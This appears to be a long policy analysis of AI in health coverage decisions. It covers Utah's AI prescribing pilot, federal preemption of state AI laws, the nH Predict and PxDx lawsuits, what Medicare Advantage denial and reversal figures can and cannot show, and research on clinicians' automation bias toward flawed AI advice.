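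Professional discipline would be weaker too. Utah agreed not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on a prescription renewed by AI. In phase three, Ann's prescription could carry the name of a physician who never saw her case, and the state would not hold that physician responsible for it.

Mello considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that one approval tends to lead quickly to others. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) already lists further pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

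Utah's pilot is not a clear example of light regulation, however. The state waived some licensing rules but imposed requirements specific to one AI system: a drug list, staged review, monthly reports and disclosure to patients. This is closer to requiring proof of safety than to relying on existing law. The pilot also differs from insurers' approve-only systems, because a wrong prescription renewal can injure the patient directly, while a wrong coverage approval mostly costs money.

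### The argument for one national standard

An insurer that operates in Maryland, Alabama and Washington has to meet different rules on reviewing its tools, certifying them and reporting their use. It might delay a tool that speeds up approvals because its lawyers can't tell whether Alabama's rule on group data allows the tool. The Trump administration argues more broadly that differing state rules could hurt American competitiveness.

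There is little evidence that state laws have slowed useful health tools. NAIC's survey found that insurers widely use AI, but it closed in January 2025, before most of these laws took effect. Insurers have also long followed different rules in different states.

A stronger argument for federal action is that Congress could require individual review of denials in self-funded employer plans, which states generally can't regulate through their insurance laws. The administration has not proposed this. Its legislative framework contains no recommendations specific to health care or claims review, according to KFF.

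### Federal moves against state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* points out that an executive order can't override state laws by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

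KFF's review of state laws on AI in coverage decisions, published in May 2026, mentions no federal lawsuit against any of them. The threat of a lawsuit could still lead states to weaken their laws or drop new ones.

In its 2026 framework, the administration asks Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. The framework would also stop states from penalizing AI developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. But it would preserve general state laws that "protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers".

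This exception would probably save ordinary insurance law, including Arizona's rule on reviewing denials, which doesn't mention AI. California's SB 1120 is harder to classify. It protects consumers but regulates AI tools by name, so an opponent could argue that it isn't a general law. The NAIC bulletin raises the same difficulty because it applies general insurance law specifically to AI.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally prevents a federal statute from overriding state insurance law unless that statute specifically relates to insurance. If Congress passed an AI law that never mentioned insurance, many state rules on coverage denials might survive it.

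The most detailed recent proposal in the House is a draft bill released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would block state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also require audits of leading AI developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

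The word "development" could matter a great deal to patients. The draft might not affect a law about who reviews Ann's denial, because that law regulates how an insurer uses AI. The draft is more likely to affect Alabama's rule against relying on group data, because a developer would have to build a model differently to comply.

Congress had reached no consensus by mid-September, and the president still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress.

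### What patients would lose

The National Health Law Program objects that federal preemption would remove state protections when no enforceable federal framework exists to replace them. It fears that states would turn to weaker rules that insurers could evade more easily. KFF sees some advantages in a single standard, which might be simpler for the public, but warns that the current federal preference for deregulation could lead to lax oversight.

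Ann could still appeal, including to a reviewer independent of her insurer, and general law on claims would still apply. In California, the older requirement for a licensed reviewer would probably survive too. But she could lose the rules that require her insurer to disclose its use of AI, check the tool's performance and let regulators inspect it. Without those rules, a regulator could still act on a bad denial but would have more trouble finding out whether the same software had produced hundreds of others.

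Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states add to it, as the Affordable Care Act did for appeals in private coverage. That would protect workers in self-funded plans without reducing Ann's protections. Insurers would still face different rules in different states, so it would not satisfy those who want a national standard mainly for uniformity.

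## Have coverage algorithms caused wrongful denials?

New rules on coverage algorithms are easier to justify if these tools have already led insurers to refuse care that patients needed. Patients suing UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna say this has happened, and the companies are contesting the suits. There is good evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly deny some care, but much weaker evidence that software is the cause, mostly because published figures don't separate the denials that involved a tool from the rest.

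### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, UnitedHealth's tool for estimating nursing stays. Its maker, naviHealth, manages care for several Medicare Advantage insurers after patients leave the hospital. naviHealth started working for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

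The tool estimates how many days of care a new patient will need by comparing her with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry. UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), lists other estimates the tool makes. For Ruth, these would include how much movement she is likely to regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and her chance of returning to the hospital.

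If 16 days is the median stay for patients like Ruth, half of them stayed longer. The estimate will also be too low if earlier denials shortened many of the stays in the database.

### Two accounts of how staff use it

UnitedHealth says naviHealth divides the work between two groups. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals, deal with patients and facilities. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, decide the cases that might end in a denial. For a patient like Ruth, the process would go like this:

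1. nH Predict estimates her length of stay and the help she will need afterward.
2. A coordinator uses the estimates to plan her discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help choose a date for reviewing her stay.
3. By that date, the coordinator collects her records from the facility. The coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them.
4. If the coordinator can't tell whether Ruth still qualifies, a medical director compares her case with Medicare's criteria. She must need skilled care every day that she can practically get only in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth says the medical director decides this without relying on nH Predict.

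UnitedHealth also says that coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023 and that naviHealth does not use it for long-term hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. Their most specific evidence about staff comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected. Potter dates the target to 2023 and says staff who missed it risked discipline.

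One percent of a 16-day prediction is less than four hours, so the goal presumably applied to an average across many patients. A coordinator who approved three extra days for Ruth would then have had to cut about three days from other patients' stays to stay on target.

Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may sign every denial while coordinators feel pressure to send that physician more cases or send them sooner. Even on UnitedHealth's account, the tool influences when a coordinator reviews a stay, and more reviews create more chances for a mistake. If each review had a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending a stay, a patient with two reviews would have about a 10 percent chance of losing care she needs, and a patient with four would have about a 19 percent chance. The tool could therefore cause wrongful denials even if no medical director ever saw its predictions.

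### What the Lokken case will decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to Potter. His estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families later joined.

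UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken had these injuries, that he appealed and that it did not cover his care after the denial. The company denies any wrongdoing.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. Both are based on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The patients must show that UnitedHealth broke that promise by using nH Predict instead.

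The case may therefore never establish whether the denials were medically wrong. The patients could win by proving that software made the decisions, even if a careful physician would have made the same ones, and UnitedHealth could win by proving that physicians made them, even badly.

The patients' main theory of damages also doesn't depend on the medical question. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for plans that promised human review and didn't deliver it. UnitedHealth has responded by invoking the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

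Before opening more of its files, UnitedHealth wanted a ruling on the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians, but the court refused. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on seven categories of evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). The table covers six of them.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
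|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and training materials for skilled nursing claims since 2017, and documents that discuss nH Predict | Policies for long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, and a broad set of documents about accepted medical standards |
| Design of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, plus the names of the people involved | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
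| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on the savings UnitedHealth expected from those claims | Its general revenue, profits and value |
| Investigations | Documents from government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on post-acute claims | Its internal investigations |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Records for other naviHealth employees |
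| Oversight | Documents on the review of nH Predict by its internal AI Review Board, and the members' names | Nothing the patients requested |

The seventh category covers the employees who helped decide when to issue notices like Ruth's. UnitedHealth had named only the physicians in the original plaintiffs' cases, and Elkins ruled that this was not enough. The company says thousands of employees took part in these decisions.

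The staff records are likely to be the most useful evidence of whether nH Predict caused the denials. If coordinators received better evaluations for matching its predictions, it would be hard to defend the claim that the tool was only a guide. The case will probably reveal less about the tool's accuracy, because without its data and code, the patients' experts can't easily rerun it on old cases to see how often it underestimated a patient's needs.

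UnitedHealth's deadline to produce the documents was extended to April 29, and the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) extended it again in May. Later that month, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It also set December 6, 2027 as the trial-ready date.

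The court may delay those dates. At a hearing on September 1, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth's new defense, gave the patients another month to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court had not certified a class by September 4, when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer, and it has not decided whether the patients' allegations are true.

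### What the Senate's figures can't show

In March, Elkins cited a Senate investigation as a reason the patients should receive records from before 2019. The majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report, *Refusal of Recovery*, in October 2024. The report examined how UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS handled requests for post-acute care, which patients receive in nursing facilities, rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022.

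The rise fits the patients' account, but several other changes could explain it. UnitedHealth's contractor, naviHealth, brought its own staff, training and procedures along with the software. It started work in July 2019, so nH Predict was already in use when the rate rose between 2020 and 2022. The 2020 rate may also have been unusually low because insurers could suspend prior authorization during the pandemic, as KFF notes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

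The Senate figures are also a poor measure of whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. They combine nursing facilities with two kinds of facility where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. They cover requests for admission, while the allegations in Lokken center on when UnitedHealth stopped paying for stays already under way. A higher denial rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

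More recent figures suggest that naviHealth denies a lot of care even without the tool. Becker's Payer Issues reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that the inspector general found high denial rates for long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024.

| Who decided | Long-term hospital requests denied | Inpatient rehabilitation requests denied |
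|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| CVS Health | 80% | 51% |
| naviHealth, for all the insurers it served | 73% | 68% |

The rates for the other 16 insurers were 42 percent for long-term hospitals and 41 percent for rehabilitation. The rows in the table overlap because naviHealth made some of the insurers' decisions.

HHS OIG reported that naviHealth also denied a larger share of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities: 14 percent, compared with 11 percent when insurers handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for these requests a year earlier. If that is true, something else accounts for the gap, such as stricter criteria, different patients or the contractor's incentives. These figures weaken the argument that the tool explains naviHealth's denials in general,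 but they don't show how it affected stays already in progress.

Comparing insurers' overall denial rates is no more reliable. According to KFF, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024, and Humana denied 5.8 percent. But UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per member and Humana handled 2.2, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Humana's rate was lower partly because it approved more requests per member.

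UnitedHealth could test the tool's effect directly by showing its predictions to some randomly chosen coordinators and hiding them from others. If patients whose coordinators saw the predictions had more stays end early, and more of them then fell or returned to the hospital, the tool would be the likely cause.

### The Humana and Cigna cases

Potter reports that Humana also used naviHealth and nH Predict and faces a class action with nearly identical allegations. Humana has said that physicians make its adverse coverage decisions and that people stay involved whenever it uses AI.

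Patients suing Cigna allege that a tool called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. Cigna says PxDx is a simple program that matches diagnosis codes with procedure codes, and that it isn't AI. The company also says the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care.

A fixed rule can still cause a wrongful denial. A doctor who signs one denial a second can't be reading patients' records, so if the allegation is true, the rule in effect made the decision. That would be clearer evidence of software deciding cases than anything yet public about nH Predict. But many of the denials could have been correct if the rule accurately identified tests the plan didn't cover for a given diagnosis. Cigna's point about timing is fair but incomplete, because a patient who gets an unexpected bill for one test may skip the next.

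### Why "90 percent" is not an error rate

The 90 percent error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is an allegation based on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth reversed. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the patients also allege a reversal rate of more than 80 percent for prior authorization denials.

The reversal rate describes decisions that UnitedHealth says its physicians made, whereas an error rate for nH Predict would compare the days it predicted with the days patients needed. The reversal rate also excludes denials that patients didn't appeal. According to Potter, the patients allege that only about 0.2 percent of people appealed. If that is a share of denials, then out of 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20, UnitedHealth reversed 18 of those, and the other 9,980 were never tested on appeal.

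Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 are more complete. KFF counted 4.1 million full or partial denials. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9.3 percent of all denials.

If everyone had appealed, the share of denials reversed could have been anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. The low figure applies if every unappealed denial would have been upheld, and the high one if every unappealed denial would have been reversed. If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *r* is the share of those appeals that succeed, the lower limit is *a* × *r* and the upper limit is 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

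The table applies the same calculation to the lawsuit's allegation and to the HHS inspector general's figures, including those in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests*.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share reversed if everyone appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation about nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to nearly 100% |
| All Medicare Advantage services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
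| Skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The range is narrower for long-term hospitals because patients appealed more of those denials and lost more of the appeals. Both ends of the range are unlikely. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but others with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can.

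The newer figures, for 2025, are harder to use. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests. The rates ranged from 5 percent at Elevance to 17 percent at UnitedHealth, according to the American Academy of Pain Medicine's *Seniors' Act and Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026). Insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*.

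Healthcare Dive reports that insurers had to publish only percentages and used inconsistent formats, so the 2025 rates may not be comparable with those for 2024. The lower reversal rate would barely change the calculation anyway. If patients again appealed 11.5 percent of denials, the possible share would range from 8 to 96 percent.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. Suppose the hospital requests a nursing stay for Ruth but leaves out the therapist's note that she needs two people to help her stand. The insurer denies the request, then approves it after the hospital appeals and includes the note. The first reviewer may have judged the incomplete file correctly, though Ruth still waited for care. AHIP raised this objection to the inspector general's 2026 findings, saying they didn't account for denials due to missing documents and other administrative problems.

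Insurers may also reverse denials on appeal for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the few denials that patients challenge. An upheld denial can also be wrong, since the insurer is judging its own decision.

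UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the appealed nursing facility denials in the inspector general's review. Missing documents could explain many of those reversals, but such a high rate gives little reason to trust the denials that nobody appealed.

### Checking the denials themselves

In an earlier audit, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS inspector general used a better method than counting appeals. The office drew a random sample of denials and had experts re-examine them, so it could find wrongful denials even if the patient never appealed.

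The sample covered 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay providers, all issued by 15 large insurers from June 1 to 7, 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases, according to Policy & Medicine. They found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules and that insurers should have paid 18 percent of the refused claims, according to *13% of denied prior authorizations met Medicare requirements, HHS says* in Becker's ASC Review. One common problem was that insurers used clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain.

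AHIP replied that the reviewers had objected to just 33 of 247 prior authorization denials, and that insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The small sample limits the audit's precision. If it were a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 18 percent, which is still far more informative than a range of 9 to 98 percent.

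The audit also suggests that many reversals happen for reasons other than a mistake in the first review. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of those, or at least 6 percent of all denials. If 13 percent of denials were wrong and every reversal corrected a wrong one, patients must have appealed nearly half of the wrong denials but only about 2 percent of the right ones. Patients and doctors probably can't tell wrong denials from right ones that reliably, so new documents likely explain some of the reversals.

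The audit can't show whether nH Predict made wrongful denials more common, because its sample week ended just over three weeks before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth. It does show that large insurers were already denying care that Medicare should have covered, so software can't be the only cause of wrongful denials.

The inspector general could use the same method on nursing stays that insurers ended early. Physicians who hadn't seen the predictions would examine two random samples of denials, one from cases where a coordinator used the tool and one from cases where nobody did. If 13 percent of denials were wrong without the tool and 20 percent were wrong with it, about 440 cases in each sample would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The audit would also have to compare how many stays insurers ended early in each group, because a tool that doubled the number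 of denials could double the number of wrongful ones without changing the percentage that were wrong.

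## Do human reviewers catch the errors AI makes?

A physician's signature on Ann's denial protects her only if the physician notices that the software's summary left out the therapist's note. Researchers have tested something similar by giving doctors AI advice with deliberate errors. The wrong advice clearly worsened the doctors' decisions, even when they had taken a course on AI and had more than ten minutes for each case.

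### Why people defer to software

Time pressure contributes to automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts had limited time for half of the images. About 7 percent of the time, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's. The time limit didn't make these errors more common, but it made them larger, and the experts relied more on the AI when rushed.

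People also anchor on the first answer they see, meaning they don't move far enough away from it. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first judgment. Ann's reviewer reads the summary first, so she may search the record for signs of recovery and overlook reasons to extend the stay.

Rejecting an AI's recommendation is usually more work than accepting it. The reviewer can accept with one click, but to reject she may have to find the therapist's note and write an explanation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to software when its output is harder to check.

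### Wrong advice from language models

The most direct test was a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three cases.

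Graders scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors with normal advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those cases account for the whole gap, the errors lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

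Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians questions and recorded their answers before showing them a language model's answers and the medical sources it cited. The doctors judged whether the sources supported the model's answers and could then change their own. Overall, the tool helped, raising their accuracy from 71 to 83 percent.

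The model also led some doctors to abandon correct answers. In 48 instances, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and the doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. When they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 instances, but when they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and some of the difference may come from harder questions. The result is still worrying for insurers' reviewers, because a summary with links to the record looks well supported even when it omits the page that matters.

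Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and its error led to a harmful change in 12 of them, which is 10 percent of the readings where the model was wrong and 0.2 percent of all readings. The overall rate is low mainly because the model made few mistakes, which supports the safety engineers' preference for fixing the tool before relying on the reviewer.

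Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes by doctors who received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers couldn't reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The result doesn't show whether the doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

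Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist. Those with access to AI did better than those without, but they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. The researchers also tested AI systems without physicians and found that omissions, such as failing to order an important test, made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Checking that each statement in the summary is true won't reveal an omission, so a reviewer has to know what else should be there.

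### Earlier experiments with radiologists and biased models

A 2023 study of mammograms produced some of the largest effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

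| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 30 percent of the later ones were wrong, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make such errors with a working product. Radiologists may do better overall with a good product, as they did in a large Swedish mammography trial.

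Also in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that diagnostic models with a systematic bias made clinicians less accurate, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar effect in 259 clinicians. Those who had used decision support before were 9 percentage points less accurate with AI than without it, and those who hadn't were 12 points less accurate.

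### Do explanations, training or warnings help?

Explanations of the AI's output have mostly failed to help clinicians catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians visual explanations of the biased models' output, but these did not remove the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that after doctors had seen a biased answer about a rare blood disease, showing them the model's written reasoning did not reduce the answer's effect on them. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, much as the cited sources did for the dermatologists.

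Training alone isn't enough to prevent the problem, since every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course. The course may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure its effect because they didn't compare these doctors with untrained ones.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Its advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each piece of advice, they saw a score and a red, yellow or green light, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, though the true benefit could plausibly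 be from 1 to 14 points.

The researchers tested the score, the light and the accuracy figure together, so it isn't clear which helped. The warning light is also AI output, so if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a doctor less likely to question it.

A tool can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. In the *Selective Prediction* experiment, this restored the accuracy of clinicians who had used decision support before, but the others regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. They also missed more diagnoses than when they worked alone, perhaps because they took a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

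### Does using AI erode skill?

A reviewer who relies on software for years may lose some of the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight growths on some days but not others. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after.

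This study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the decline.

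The clinics' results with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of AI-assisted procedures, also below the rate before AI was introduced. Lost skill might explain this if the AI helped very little, but a change in workload or patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed.

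A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7 percent of procedures before they used AI and in 30.0 percent after they stopped. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss of skill may fade once a doctor stops using AI.

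An insurer's reviewers would probably be in the same position as the Polish doctors, since they would keep using the software. They could get worse at finding a therapist's note in 200 pages of records, though there is no direct evidence for this. An insurer could check whether this is happening by regularly giving them a few cases without a summary.

### What is known about insurance reviewers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives insurance reviewers wrong AI advice. Stanford researchers say no study has compared denials, or denials that insurers later reversed, in reviews with and without AI (quoted in *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, Becker's Payer Issues). Insurers haven't disclosed how long reviewers spend on the files they deny. In *Denial*, Mello (2024) warned that AI in insurance review can go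 wrong when people "do not provide the expected bulwark against error".

The results from clinicians probably apply to reviewers in direction but not in size. Reviewers are often physicians or nurses, and they read the same kinds of records. In some ways their position is worse, because they don't meet the patient, may see a summary first, and may feel pressure from their employer to side with the tool, as the Stanford researchers also point out. Most participants in the experiments had all the facts of the case, whereas a reviewer who reads only a summary may never see the fact that would reveal the error.

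Reviewers can check a case against written criteria, which is easier than working out an unknown diagnosis. Coverage software may be wrong less often than the advice in the experiments, where researchers planted errors in up to half of the cases. Fewer errors would mean fewer harmed patients, but each error might be harder to catch if reviewers come to trust the tool after a long run of correct recommendations.

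### How many errors a better review could catch

As an example with invented numbers, suppose software recommends 10,000 denials in a year and 800 are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers who spend two minutes on a summary catch 30 percent of the errors, while those who spend 20 minutes on the full record catch 80 percent.

| | Two-minute review | Twenty-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 | 640 |
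| Patients wrongly denied care | 560 | 160 |
| Hours of review | 333 | 3,333 |
| Full-time reviewers, at 1,600 hours a year each | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The longer review saves 400 more patients from a wrongful denial and takes 3,000 more hours, or 7.5 hours for each of those patients. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour, that is $1,125 per patient. This seems cheap compared with Ann falling and breaking her other hip. But the insurer pays for both the reviewer's time and the care, so it has a financial reason to prefer the short review. At the pace patients allege for Cigna's PxDx tool, one doctor could sign all 10,000 denials in under four hours.

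The weakest assumption is that more time would raise the catch rate so much. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. An insurer could pay for 20-minute reviews and still catch far fewer than 80 percent of the errors if reviewers spent the time confirming what they had read in the summary.

A faster option is to concentrate on suspicious cases. Suppose a second program flags 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations, including 600 of the 800 errors. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each flagged case and two minutes on each of the others, they catch 540 errors in about 933 hours. That is 84 percent as many errors as the longer review catches, in 28 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found that AI models from different companies catch some of each other's mistakes, so a second program could plausibly flag errors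 this way. However, reviewers might treat unflagged cases as safe and give very little attention to the 200 errors among them.

### Designing a review that catches errors

One way to reduce anchoring is to have reviewers record a decision and a reason before they see the AI's recommendation. The clearest test of this is *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), which randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers to judge classroom problems either before or after seeing AI advice. Those who judged first had nearly twice the odds of a correct final answer when the advice was misleading, but the order made no clear difference when the advice was sound.

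The evidence from doctors is less favorable to judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and found no significant difference in overall scores. The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 percent better on final diagnoses and next steps. But the AI was usually right, so the trial is weak evidence of how well physicians resist bad advice. The dermatologists also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Judging first seems worth requiring for denials, but it won't be enough alone.

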